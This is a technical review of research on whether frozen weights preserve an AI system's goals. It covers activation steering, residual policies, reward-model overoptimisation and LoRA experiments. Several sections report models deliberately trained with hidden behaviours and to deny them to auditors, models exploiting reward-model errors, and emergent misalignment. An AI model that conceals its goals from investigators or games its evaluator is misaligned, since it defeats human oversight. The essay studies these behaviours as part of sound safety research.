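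To test whether these channels affect the agent's choices, the researchers replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the location of the cheese, since the second figure would otherwise be close to zero. A broader test, which averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square, gave a smaller contrast: 1.26% with the cheese in a different place and 0.88% with it in the same place.

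### Moving the target

Mini and colleagues next edited the activations directly. They set a single activation in one of the eleven channels to +5.5 and let the network finish its forward pass. The agent often went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation and ignored the real cheese. The weights and the other 32,767 activations at that point in the network were unchanged.

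The edit did not always work. To measure how well it worked for each square, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps on the shortest path to the target square, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent takes the correct step from square $s_i$. In 13 by 13 mazes, $P$ averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven, using a weaker setting of +1.0 in each of the eleven.

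These figures are typical probabilities per step, and the chance of following the whole path is much lower. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6% of the time. In both cases, it could also arrive after a detour.

Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target, so the old attraction to the corner still influenced the edited agent. Putting real cheese on a square drew the agent there more reliably than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other mechanisms for seeking cheese that they did not find.

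They also tried changing how strongly the agent pursued each goal. They recorded the activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector while the agent was running made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent there more strongly, but subtracting it did not weaken the attraction.

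### Whether frozen weights keep a goal safe

Freezing an agent's weights does not guarantee that its goal stays the same, because where the agent heads can also depend on its activations. In the maze network, the weights enable the agent to go to a marked place, but the mark itself is in the activations, which the network recomputes for every screen. The edit moved the mark without changing the weights, and the agent followed it.

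One can reasonably describe a single edit as giving the network a false reading of where the cheese was, while its goal was still the cheese. Some evidence supports this description, since subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. But if a new module marked the exit in every maze, the composed system would go to the exit wherever it was and pass the cheese on the way. Its objective would be different because its choices would consistently bring about a different result, even if the frozen part still processed the mark as cheese.

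Mini and colleagues made their edits by hand instead of building such a module. They picked the target squares, found the channels by inspection and tuned the strength of the edit. Their results show that a fixed network can pursue a moved target, but they do not show that training would produce a module that moves it.

Some agents are designed to take their direction from a separate input. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed policies that steer a simulated robot through a U-shaped maze using a learned direction signal. The policies reached the goal in 45.8% of trials with the normal signal and 0.2% with the signal reversed. The signal therefore controls whether a fixed policy reaches its goal, but the failures don't show that the policies were competently pursuing a different goal.

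### Modules that learn to steer

Trained modules can redirect frozen robot policies. Many robot policies start from random noise and turn it step by step into a sequence of movements, a process called denoising. In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) used a task reward to train a small module to choose the starting noise. The frozen policy becomes, in effect, part of the environment that the module learns to control. On a real robot, the success rate rose in some cases from 20% to 90% in fewer than 50 episodes.

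The noise-choosing module can forget earlier tasks as it learns new ones. Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Dream to Remember*, trained one such module on eight new simulated tasks in a row. By the end, success on each task had fallen by an average of 78.3 points since the module learned it, and success on the tasks that the frozen policy could already do had fallen by 30.8 points. They write that steering "only moves forgetting to the shared steering network". When they made the module rehearse earlier tasks in a learned simulation, forgetting fell to 8.3 points and the policy's original skills survived. Returning to ordinary random noise switches the steering off and restores the original policy.

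The closest trained counterpart to the maze edits is a set of 64 directions that can be added to a frozen policy's internal representation of its next movements. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them*, Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) trained each direction to have a consistent effect across scenes and a different effect from the others. To steer the robot, a person or another model supplies a target position, and the system combines the directions that move the gripper towards it.

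On 62 simulated tasks that the policy usually failed, steering raised the success rate from 5.3% to 20.6%, while random directions of the same size gave 4.9%. On a real robot arm, steering raised the score from 32% to 79%. In one scene, the unsteered policy picked up the wrong object in all 32 attempts, and with steering it picked up the requested butter in 26.

Gökmen and colleagues also show that their method can make a movement more or less likely only if the policy already gives it some probability. This limits which movements the robot can make but not which target it aims for, so a wrong target still sends the arm to the wrong place. Steering can also do harm when the policy is already right. It lowered success from 96.4% to 84.1% on familiar tasks with reworded instructions. As in the maze study, the target came from outside, so the module had learned to redirect the robot without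 learning to choose its target.

Other experiments test whether ordinary training produces changes of the same form as a hand-made vector. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, examined six image generators that others had improved with reinforcement learning. They added a small set of learned vectors, identical for every prompt, to the original frozen generators and recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the improvement in reward. Vectors made by averaging the difference in activations, which is closer to how Mini and colleagues made theirs, recovered only 12.2% to 79.0%. The gains were in tasks such as rendering text correctly, so this is evidence about performance, not about an agent's goals. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports similar results for mathematics, where vectors trained with reinforcement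 learning nearly always improved language models about as much as training every weight.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), by Wang, Engels and colleagues, studies the case closest to a change in what a system prefers. They trained LoRA adapters on a language model, Gemma 3 12B, including some that made it consistently choose either risky or safe options. Each adapter they examined added a vector along almost the same line at nearly every token they checked, even in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Training a single vector directly, without LoRA, worked at least as well. They hypothesise that both methods push the activations towards a concept that the frozen model already represents.

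In tasks where the model had to learn what a code name stood for, Wang, Engels and colleagues also built a vector by hand, subtracting the activations for the code name from those for the real thing. This vector worked in early layers but pointed in a very different direction from the trained one, and repeated training runs also produced different vectors. Someone looking for a known direction could therefore miss a trained change with the same effect.

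A constant vector can produce conditional behaviour. The researchers trained one to make the model take risks only after a trigger in the prompt, and it succeeded on nearly all new examples of the same kind. The vector was the same with and without the trigger, so the difference in behaviour came from how the frozen layers processed the prompt. For the unconditional preference for risk or safety, the main test was whether the model could describe its own attitude to risk, which is weaker evidence of a new objective than its choices in unfamiliar situations would be.

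## Changing how a frozen network's outputs are used

A new module placed after a frozen network determines how the network's outputs are used. In the formula $a = h(x, f(x))$, the frozen part $f$ might predict the consequences of an action, propose an action or score a result. The module $h$ can put the same outputs to a different use, sometimes by changing only one number.

### Predictions and the weights on them

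The effect is easiest to see in an agent that keeps its predictions separate from its preferences. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each step of an agent's experience by a list of features $\phi$, such as the numbers of parcels delivered and coins collected. They write the reward as a weighted sum of these features:

$$r = \phi^\top w$$

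The value of an action $a$ in situation $s$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows policy $\pi$. Each further step into the future multiplies the reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Substituting the weighted sum gives

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i r_{t+i+1}\right] = \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i \phi_{t+i+1}\right]^\top w = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

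The weights $w$ can move outside the expectation because they are the same at every step. The remaining part, $\psi^\pi$, is the successor features, the expected discounted sum of each feature. Once a network has learned $\psi^\pi$, engineers can freeze the network and change only $w$.

Suppose that at a junction the frozen network predicts 3 deliveries and 1 coin if the agent goes left, and 1 delivery and 4 coins if it goes right.

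| Weights on (deliveries, coins) | Value of left, (3, 1) | Value of right, (1, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | Left |
| (2, 1) | 7 | 6 | Left |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 5 | Right |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 4 | Right |
| (−1, 0) | −3 | −1 | Right |

The agent chooses Left exactly when $3w_1 + w_2 > w_1 + 4w_2$, which simplifies to $2w_1 > 3w_2$. With positive weights, this means a delivery must be worth more than one and a half coins for the agent to choose Left. The agent's choice changes even though the frozen weights stay the same.

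The weights $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$ both send the agent right, but the first makes it seek coins and the second makes it avoid deliveries. If there were a third exit with no deliveries and no coins, the two weightings would lead to different choices. The coin seeker would still go right, since it values that exit at 4 and the new one at 0, while the delivery avoider would take the new exit, which it values at 0, over the right exit, which it values at −1.

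Barreto and colleagues designed their method for such changes and compared $w$ to the tastes of an animal that is sometimes thirsty and sometimes hungry. In one experiment, an agent crossed four rooms to reach a goal and could pick up three classes of object on the way. The researchers drew each class's reward at random between −1 and 1 for each of 250 tasks, so the agent could need to avoid objects that had been worth collecting in the previous task. Whenever the task changed, the agent stored its successor features and started a new set. Its average return was more than twice that of an earlier method for reusing old policies.

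### Guarantees for the new reward

The stored predictions assume that the agent takes one action and then goes back to its old policy. With new weights, it will also act differently later on. Barreto and colleagues deal with this through generalised policy improvement. Given $n$ stored policies and estimates $\tilde Q^{\pi_i}$ of their values under the new weights, the agent takes the action

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \tilde Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

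If every estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true value, the new policy can do worse than the best stored one only by a limited amount:

$$\max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

If the estimates are exact, the new policy earns at least as much of the new reward as any stored policy would. If the estimates are off by up to 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, it could earn up to 2 less than the best stored policy.

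This guarantee doesn't protect the old reward. For the weights $(-1, 0)$, it promises that the agent will avoid deliveries at least as well as its best stored policy does. That may not be very well, because a second theorem bounds the shortfall from the best possible policy by

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert+\epsilon\right)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the feature list and $w_j$ are the weights for which the agent already has an optimal policy. Reversing $(1, 0)$ to $(-1, 0)$ is a distance of 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\phi_{\max} = 1$ and no errors, the bound is 40. But total reward can only range from −10 to 10, so no policy could fall short by more than 20 and the bound is useless. An agent that has only ever learned to make deliveries may be clumsy at avoiding them. The frozen predictions also limit which rewards the agent can evaluate, since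 no weights on deliveries and coins can express a preference for working quietly.

In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) gave an algorithm for choosing which policies to store so that generalised policy improvement becomes optimal. The stored set contains an optimal policy for every choice of non-negative weights that add up to 1. Fixing the total does not rule out any optimal policy, because multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which policy is best. Requiring non-negative weights does exclude reversals such as $(-1, 0)$, unless designers also include the negative of each feature as a feature.

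Such sets often grow exponentially with the number of features. In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of stored policies by training a new module that sets temporary weights in each situation. They prove that the system can then act optimally for every non-negative choice of task weights with no more stored policies than the 2022 method needs. In a simulated mining task, two or three policies were enough for nearly optimal results.

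The new module can also pursue goals that no fixed weights express. In a grid world, Alegre and colleagues first learned a set of policies, then trained the module on a reward for collecting every item of one type before any of the other. The module succeeded, while an agent trained on the task from scratch failed. So the stored predictions made it easier to learn a goal outside the tasks they came from.

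### Corrections to a frozen policy

If the frozen part outputs an action, a new module can add a correction to it. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, define the combined policy as

$$\pi_\theta(s) = \pi(s) + f_\theta(s)$$

where $\pi$ is fixed and training adjusts only the residual $f_\theta$. The residual's last layer starts at zero, so the robot initially behaves as before. As with the noise-choosing module of Wagenmaker and colleagues, the frozen policy becomes part of the environment in which the new module learns.

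In one simulated task, the fixed policy was designed to push a high-friction block to a target. When the researchers made the block slippery, the policy pushed it off the table. After a million simulation steps, the trained residual had corrected this. The objective stayed the same because the reward was still for getting the block to the target, but a reward for pushing blocks off the table could have trained the residual to do that instead.

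Silver and colleagues describe a spectrum of uses. If the frozen policy is nearly perfect, the residual makes small corrections. If the frozen policy is poor, its actions are only "hints" that guide exploration. To work out when the correction can override the frozen policy, assume that each component of an action lies between −1 and 1, as in their experiments. Let $b$ be the frozen policy's action, and suppose the correction can be anything from $-\alpha$ to $\alpha$.

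| Frozen action $b$ | Limit $\alpha$ | Possible final actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 2 | −1 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.15 |

With a limit of 2, the correction $a^* - b$ produces any permitted action $a^*$, whatever the frozen policy does. With a smaller limit, the correction can still reverse a movement whenever $\alpha$ is larger than the size of $b$. At a limit of 0.1, it can reverse the frozen policy's fine adjustments but not its large movements. Small corrections can also add up. Unless the frozen policy steers back, twenty corrections of 0.1 in the same direction shift the total movement by 2, twice the largest single action.

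Designers already use such limits. *BeTAIL* (2024), which trains agents to race cars, keeps the residual between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) multiplies a bounded residual by a factor $\lambda$ to stop it "completely overriding the original action". The researchers tune $\lambda$ to balance task success against fidelity to the original behaviour, so they may loosen the limit if the task requires it.

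The frozen policy can be very large, since training the residual does not require access to the policy's internals. In *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a residual directly on a real humanoid robot with two five-fingered hands, with only success or failure as the reward signal. The residual receives the frozen policy's action as an input, which helps it make precise corrections but would also make it easy to cancel the action if the limit on the residual's size allowed. They control that size to keep the robot fairly close to its original behaviour, especially early in training.

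### Looking for the goal in one component

Engineers could try to preserve an agent's goal by finding and freezing the component that contains it, such as the preferences $w$ in an agent with successor features. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why this is difficult. They study how to infer people's preferences from their behavior, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

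They describe an agent as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is to choose a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Three pairs fit every policy:

- a planner that always outputs $\pi$, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else;
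- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

The last pair illustrates a general rule that reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged. For any planner $p$, define an opposite planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out strange pairs. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. In any reasonable programming language, they argue, the three pairs above are among the simplest, and a doubly reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Choosing between the pairs therefore requires assumptions about the agent's rationality or preferences that an observer cannot infer from its behaviour alone.

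The same ambiguity affects what freezing preserves. Suppose one system stores the expected deliveries for left and right, 3 and 1, and picks the higher number. Another stores −3 and −1 and picks the lower. Both go left. Engineers then freeze the stored numbers in each system and replace the rest with a module that picks the higher number. The first system still goes left, but the second now goes right. Only the first kept its objective, even though the two systems had behaved identically and the engineers froze the same component in each.

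To infer what a system pursues from a component that resembles a reward, one must therefore also know how the rest of the system uses that component. The CoinRun agent's critic, for example, predicted poorly where the agent went.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns what can be inferred from behaviour alone. Engineers can also inspect and edit a network's internal activations, as Mini and colleagues did in the maze agent. They can still compare behaviour too, because every pair of planner and reward that fits a policy produces the same actions, and so the same effects. The pairs differ in what would happen if someone replaced the planner or the reward.

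### Training against a frozen evaluator

The case for freezing is strongest when the frozen part is the evaluator. If a frozen network scores results by how well they match what developers want, and training rewards a new policy for high scores, then training doesn't favor a policy that inverts the scores, so the evaluator seems to keep the new policy's goal tied to the developers' goal.

Developers of language models often use such an evaluator, called a reward model. They train it on comparisons between responses to predict which ones people prefer, then train a policy to produce responses that score highly. But the reward model may misjudge responses unlike those it was trained on, and the policy can earn high scores from these errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing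 apologies.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how such errors grow. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then optimised policies against these smaller models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

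As the policies moved away from their starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. To measure the movement, Gao and colleagues used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same responses. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold scores relative to the starting policy closely followed

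$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on factors such as the size of the reward model. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$ and returns to its starting level at $d = 5$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the score declined more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after the extra length stops being useful.

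More recent training with language models as judges shows the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o mini scoring each answer against a fixed list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, they tested the model on a separate set of medical questions, and both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored its answers.

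The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Yang and colleagues point out that the stronger judge measures quality imperfectly. But a constant bias in either judge would only shift its curve up or down, so it can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. They also found that the answers became more like templates. The falling score is unlikely to be a simple loss of skill, because the policy was still getting better at satisfying the training judge.

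Yang and colleagues argue that keeping the evaluator fixed made it easier to exploit, because a trick that satisfied a criterion at one step would keep earning rewards at every later step. Randomly removing about half the criteria at each step preserved quality better. Over steps 400 to 600, the average score from the stronger judge was 30.1% in medicine, compared with 28.2% under the fixed evaluator, and 57.4% in science, compared with 50.4%. The scores still declined after their peaks.

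Testing the evaluator before freezing it may not reveal the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before scoring. They consistently did better than simpler ones on validation tests, but this advantage shrank and often reversed when developers optimised policies against them.

### Staying near familiar inputs

A frozen evaluator can still be useful if the policy keeps producing responses that the evaluator can judge. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a penalty on KL divergence keeps a policy near the reward model's training data and prevents extreme overoptimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

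In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show both the danger and a way to reduce it. They froze a critic that had learned to predict whether a language model's solution to a mathematics problem would be correct, and used it as the only reward for further training. The critic tended to score longer solutions lower, even when they were equally correct. Trained on the raw scores, the policy shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps and stopped reasoning.

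The researchers then corrected the scores for length and gave a reward of 1 to those above a threshold and 0 to those below it. Raising a score further above the threshold now earned no extra reward, and three training runs of 310 to 378 steps stayed stable. After 300 steps, the policy from one run averaged 41.1% on four tests, compared with 41.8% for a policy trained with correct answers and 40.0% for the starting policy. The critic remained as good at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Its performance declined significantly only in a run without the threshold, where the policy almost stopped finishing its responses. Li and colleagues attribute this decline to the critic being "handed a population it was never fitted on", rather than to the critic itself getting worse.

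This supports using a frozen evaluator on familiar responses, but the test was mild. The critic came from the same training run as the starting policy, only 100 steps later, and the policy's accuracy changed by little more than a point.

How far a policy can usefully move depends on how much the evaluator has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true quality is at most

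$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how much response quality varies, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, allowing more divergence cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting the evaluator's errors.

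Because of the logarithm, extra data increases the gain only slowly. Aouad and colleagues increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 in their experiments, using a large reward model in place of human annotators. The best achievable gain was nearly linear in $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range. A developer who wants to move the policy much further from its starting point therefore needs far more comparisons.

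Training can harm a model's performance even when it changes the policy only slightly. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions with an imperfect reward. Between steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. The recorded KL divergence was still only about 0.007. The sample is small, but the result fits Gao and colleagues' warning that a very small, well-targeted change to a policy can substantially alter its behaviour.

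## Evidence from language models with frozen base weights

Researchers have used LoRA adapters to give frozen language models secret loyalties, harmful habits and safer responses, so adapters can clearly change behaviour. It is harder to tell whether an adapter has changed the model's goals or only how it answers.

### Fourteen hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares methods of finding hidden behaviours, using 56 models built for the purpose. Each model is Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with rank-64 LoRA adapters and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Others withhold information from users who might harm animals, or give only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. A few behaviours mostly affect the model's manner, such as growing much more cheerful as a conversation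 goes on.

The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways. They trained one adapter on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and another on 40,000 documents describing tests in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. They then trained each model not to admit its behaviour, again in two ways, which gave four models per behaviour.

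The researchers tested each model on 50 generated scenarios that were likely to bring out its behaviour, and a language model judged how many responses showed it. All 56 models showed their behaviour more often than the original Llama did. Because the base weights were the same, the difference came from the adapters.

Standard tests would have revealed little of this. On four tests of instruction following, three of the models kept on average 95.4% of the original model's performance. There were some side effects, such as models inventing facts about themselves and wandering off topic.

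### Fewer confessions with the first adapter frozen

After the first round of training, many of the models readily admitted their behaviour when asked. To prevent this, the researchers froze the first adapter, trained a second one on conversations designed to extract a confession, and added the two together. The models then confessed far less often, even when asked new questions, but still showed the behaviour. Confessions fell most when the training data included both evasive answers to imitate and confessions to avoid.

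Neither the base model nor the first adapter changed at this stage, yet the composed system now gave different answers to questions about itself.

The researchers then measured how easily an automated investigator could find the behaviours. The investigator, built on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model at length and made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, 35.5% of audits succeeded. With the best tool, 58.0% did. This tool had another model write many text openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

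Success also depended on how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that learned from documents and were trained only to imitate evasive answers, but 22.2% for models that learned from demonstrations and were trained both to imitate evasive answers and to avoid confessions. These figures measure how hard a behaviour is to find, not whether it is an objective. For example, a model's tendency to grow more cheerful over a conversation could be hard to identify without serving any goal.

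### Playing a named character

Some of the behaviours look like goals. A model that favours one country across many policy questions would have to say different things about trade, energy and defence to produce a similar result. But the experiment is limited evidence about objectives, because every evaluation included an instruction telling the models that they were PRISM-4, developed by "Nexus Research". The instruction did not mention the behaviour, but the adapters had already associated that name with it.

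This matters most for the models trained on documents. Those documents present the behaviour as a fact about PRISM-4, so a model could pass the test just by learning that fact and playing the role. Its choices would still have the described effect while the instruction was in place. Running the same scenarios without the instruction, or under another name, would show whether the pattern extends beyond the role.

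Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues generated the test scenarios in much the same way as the training conversations, so a high score from the models trained on demonstrations could reflect a habit that works only in familiar scenarios. Evidence that these models have an objective would have to come from situations where the same result requires an action they have never practised.

### Pleasing an imaginary reward model

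An earlier experiment on the same base model comes closer to such a test. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, set out to give Llama the objective of scoring well with a reward model, whatever users wanted. They trained rank-256 adapters in three stages, freezing the earlier adapters each time and adding them all together at the end:

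1. The model read documents about a fictional study, which reported 52 errors that reward models make. For example, they supposedly prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is completely out of place.
2. It learned from pairs of responses to prefer the one that exploited more of these errors. The researchers kept five of the errors out of this training.
3. It learned not to reveal what it was doing.

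After the second stage, the model exploited the five omitted errors more often, as well as those it had practised. New behaviours with a common result are better evidence of an objective than repetition of a practised behaviour. The third stage reduced confessions almost to zero, but the exploitation continued.

However, the first-stage documents had described all the errors, including the omitted ones. The model might have learned to do whatever those documents said reward models like, without learning to seek high scores in general. To test this, the researchers gave the model news articles that attributed a new preference either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. A model that seeks high scores from reward models should follow the preference more often when the article attributes it to a reward model. Training increased the difference between the two cases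 only slightly in Llama, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. In an earlier version of the experiment with Claude Haiku, the difference had increased by 11 percentage points. The evidence that the Llama adapters created a general objective is therefore weak.

When the researchers trained the model to imitate high-scoring responses instead of training it on paired responses, it exploited the practised errors more than it had after reading the documents, but the omitted errors less. They suggest that their filtering had left in some examples where the model could have exploited an omitted error but didn't, and that imitating these examples taught it not to exploit such errors.

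### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In those experiments the researchers chose the behaviour they wanted, but training can also have effects that nobody intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that language models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, often appears when training changes only an adapter.

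In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-32B. They asked each trained model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, and a language model judged the answers. The table shows the share of answers that were coherent but clearly at odds with human values.

| Training data | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
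|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Secure code | about 0.1% | about 0.2% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Training on insecure code produced broad misbehaviour only with LoRA, which freezes the base weights, and one of the five LoRA runs produced almost none. Training on bad medical advice produced it with both methods, though those figures come from single runs. Freezing the base weights therefore did not prevent broad misbehaviour with either dataset.

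How far the misbehaviour spreads depends on what the user asks the model to do. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on 12 sets of harmful responses, covering three topics (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). They tested each adapted model on every combination of topic and task. Misbehaviour generally spread more easily to a new topic than to a new task. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice usually gave bad financial advice too, but its summaries were less affected.

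This pattern could mean that the adapter mainly taught the model a way of performing a task. If the model had acquired a general aim of harming people, its summaries might be harmful too. But some requests leave less room for harm, and prompts that a separate model rated as offering more opportunity for a coherent harmful answer produced more such answers. A fair test would compare tasks that offer equal opportunity for harm.

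A model can acquire the same tendencies from data that contain nothing harmful. Askin and colleagues used misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B as teachers for the original model. The student wrote its own responses to harmless prompts, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given each word. The original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%. After this training, the students gave them 67.2% of the time when the prompts covered many topics and 24.5% when they were mathematics problems. Someone who read only the training text could miss the source of the misalignment.

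### Doubts about recovery and internal signs

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust these findings are. They froze Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and trained adapters of rank 1 and rank 32 on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first phase made the model broadly misaligned, as earlier work had found. In the second phase, it recovered after only about 40 safe examples. It then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

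The recovered model seemed immune only because the safe answers in the data were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, a second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

Rao and colleagues also looked for internal signs of the change in behaviour. Earlier research had reported that the direction of a rank-1 adapter turns sharply when misalignment appears. They saw one such turn in the first phase, but it did not happen when the behaviour changed and did not recur in later phases.

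They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than researchers have claimed, but not that the effect is absent. Their results cast more doubt on claims about recovery and internal signs than on the initial misbehaviour, which they reproduced with both adapters. The doubt about recovery extends to other studies. Askin and colleagues found that safe training data on almost any topic and task brought misaligned answers close to zero. This would be reassuring if the improvement lasted through later training.

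### Does low rank encourage misbehaviour?

Cundy (2025), a researcher at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, suggests in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* that LoRA's limited capacity may cause this misalignment. Cundy argues that a small adapter has little capacity to build a new skill such as writing insecure code. It can reduce its training error more easily by strengthening the model's existing ability to write like a malicious person, who would produce such code.

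If this hypothesis is right, misalignment should peak at intermediate ranks, because the smallest adapters cannot learn much and the largest can learn the skill itself. Cundy tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, with three runs at each, and found a peak around rank 50. But only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and two questions accounted for most of the effect. Limited capacity alone would also not explain why some misalignment remained at the highest ranks.

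Drake and Eberstadt found a different pattern in the general-purpose version of the model. The share of misaligned answers was highest at rank 1, at 10.4%, and fell to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. These results support the idea that extra capacity reduces the effect, but they do not support the predicted peak. Each figure comes from a single run, and higher-rank adapters also reached a lower training error, so rank may not be the only cause. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model, misalignment was about 2% or less at every rank.

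If the hypothesis is right, restricting training to a small adapter can make a broad change in the model's character more likely, because a narrow solution needs more parameters. The evidence for this is limited to training on insecure code and a few related models. Training on bad medical advice had a strong effect even when every weight could change.

### Adding safe behaviour

Small adapters can also make a model safer. Training a language model to reason through hard problems often weakens its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and restoring that tendency by full fine-tuning can damage its reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, instead used LoRA to train three reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals.

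The adapted models were about as safe as fully fine-tuned ones, and their scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to those of the original models, with slight drops in some cases. Adapters of rank 1 were enough, which fits the evidence from TinyLoRA that a very small update can have a large effect. However, the tests used direct requests, not prompts designed to get around a refusal.

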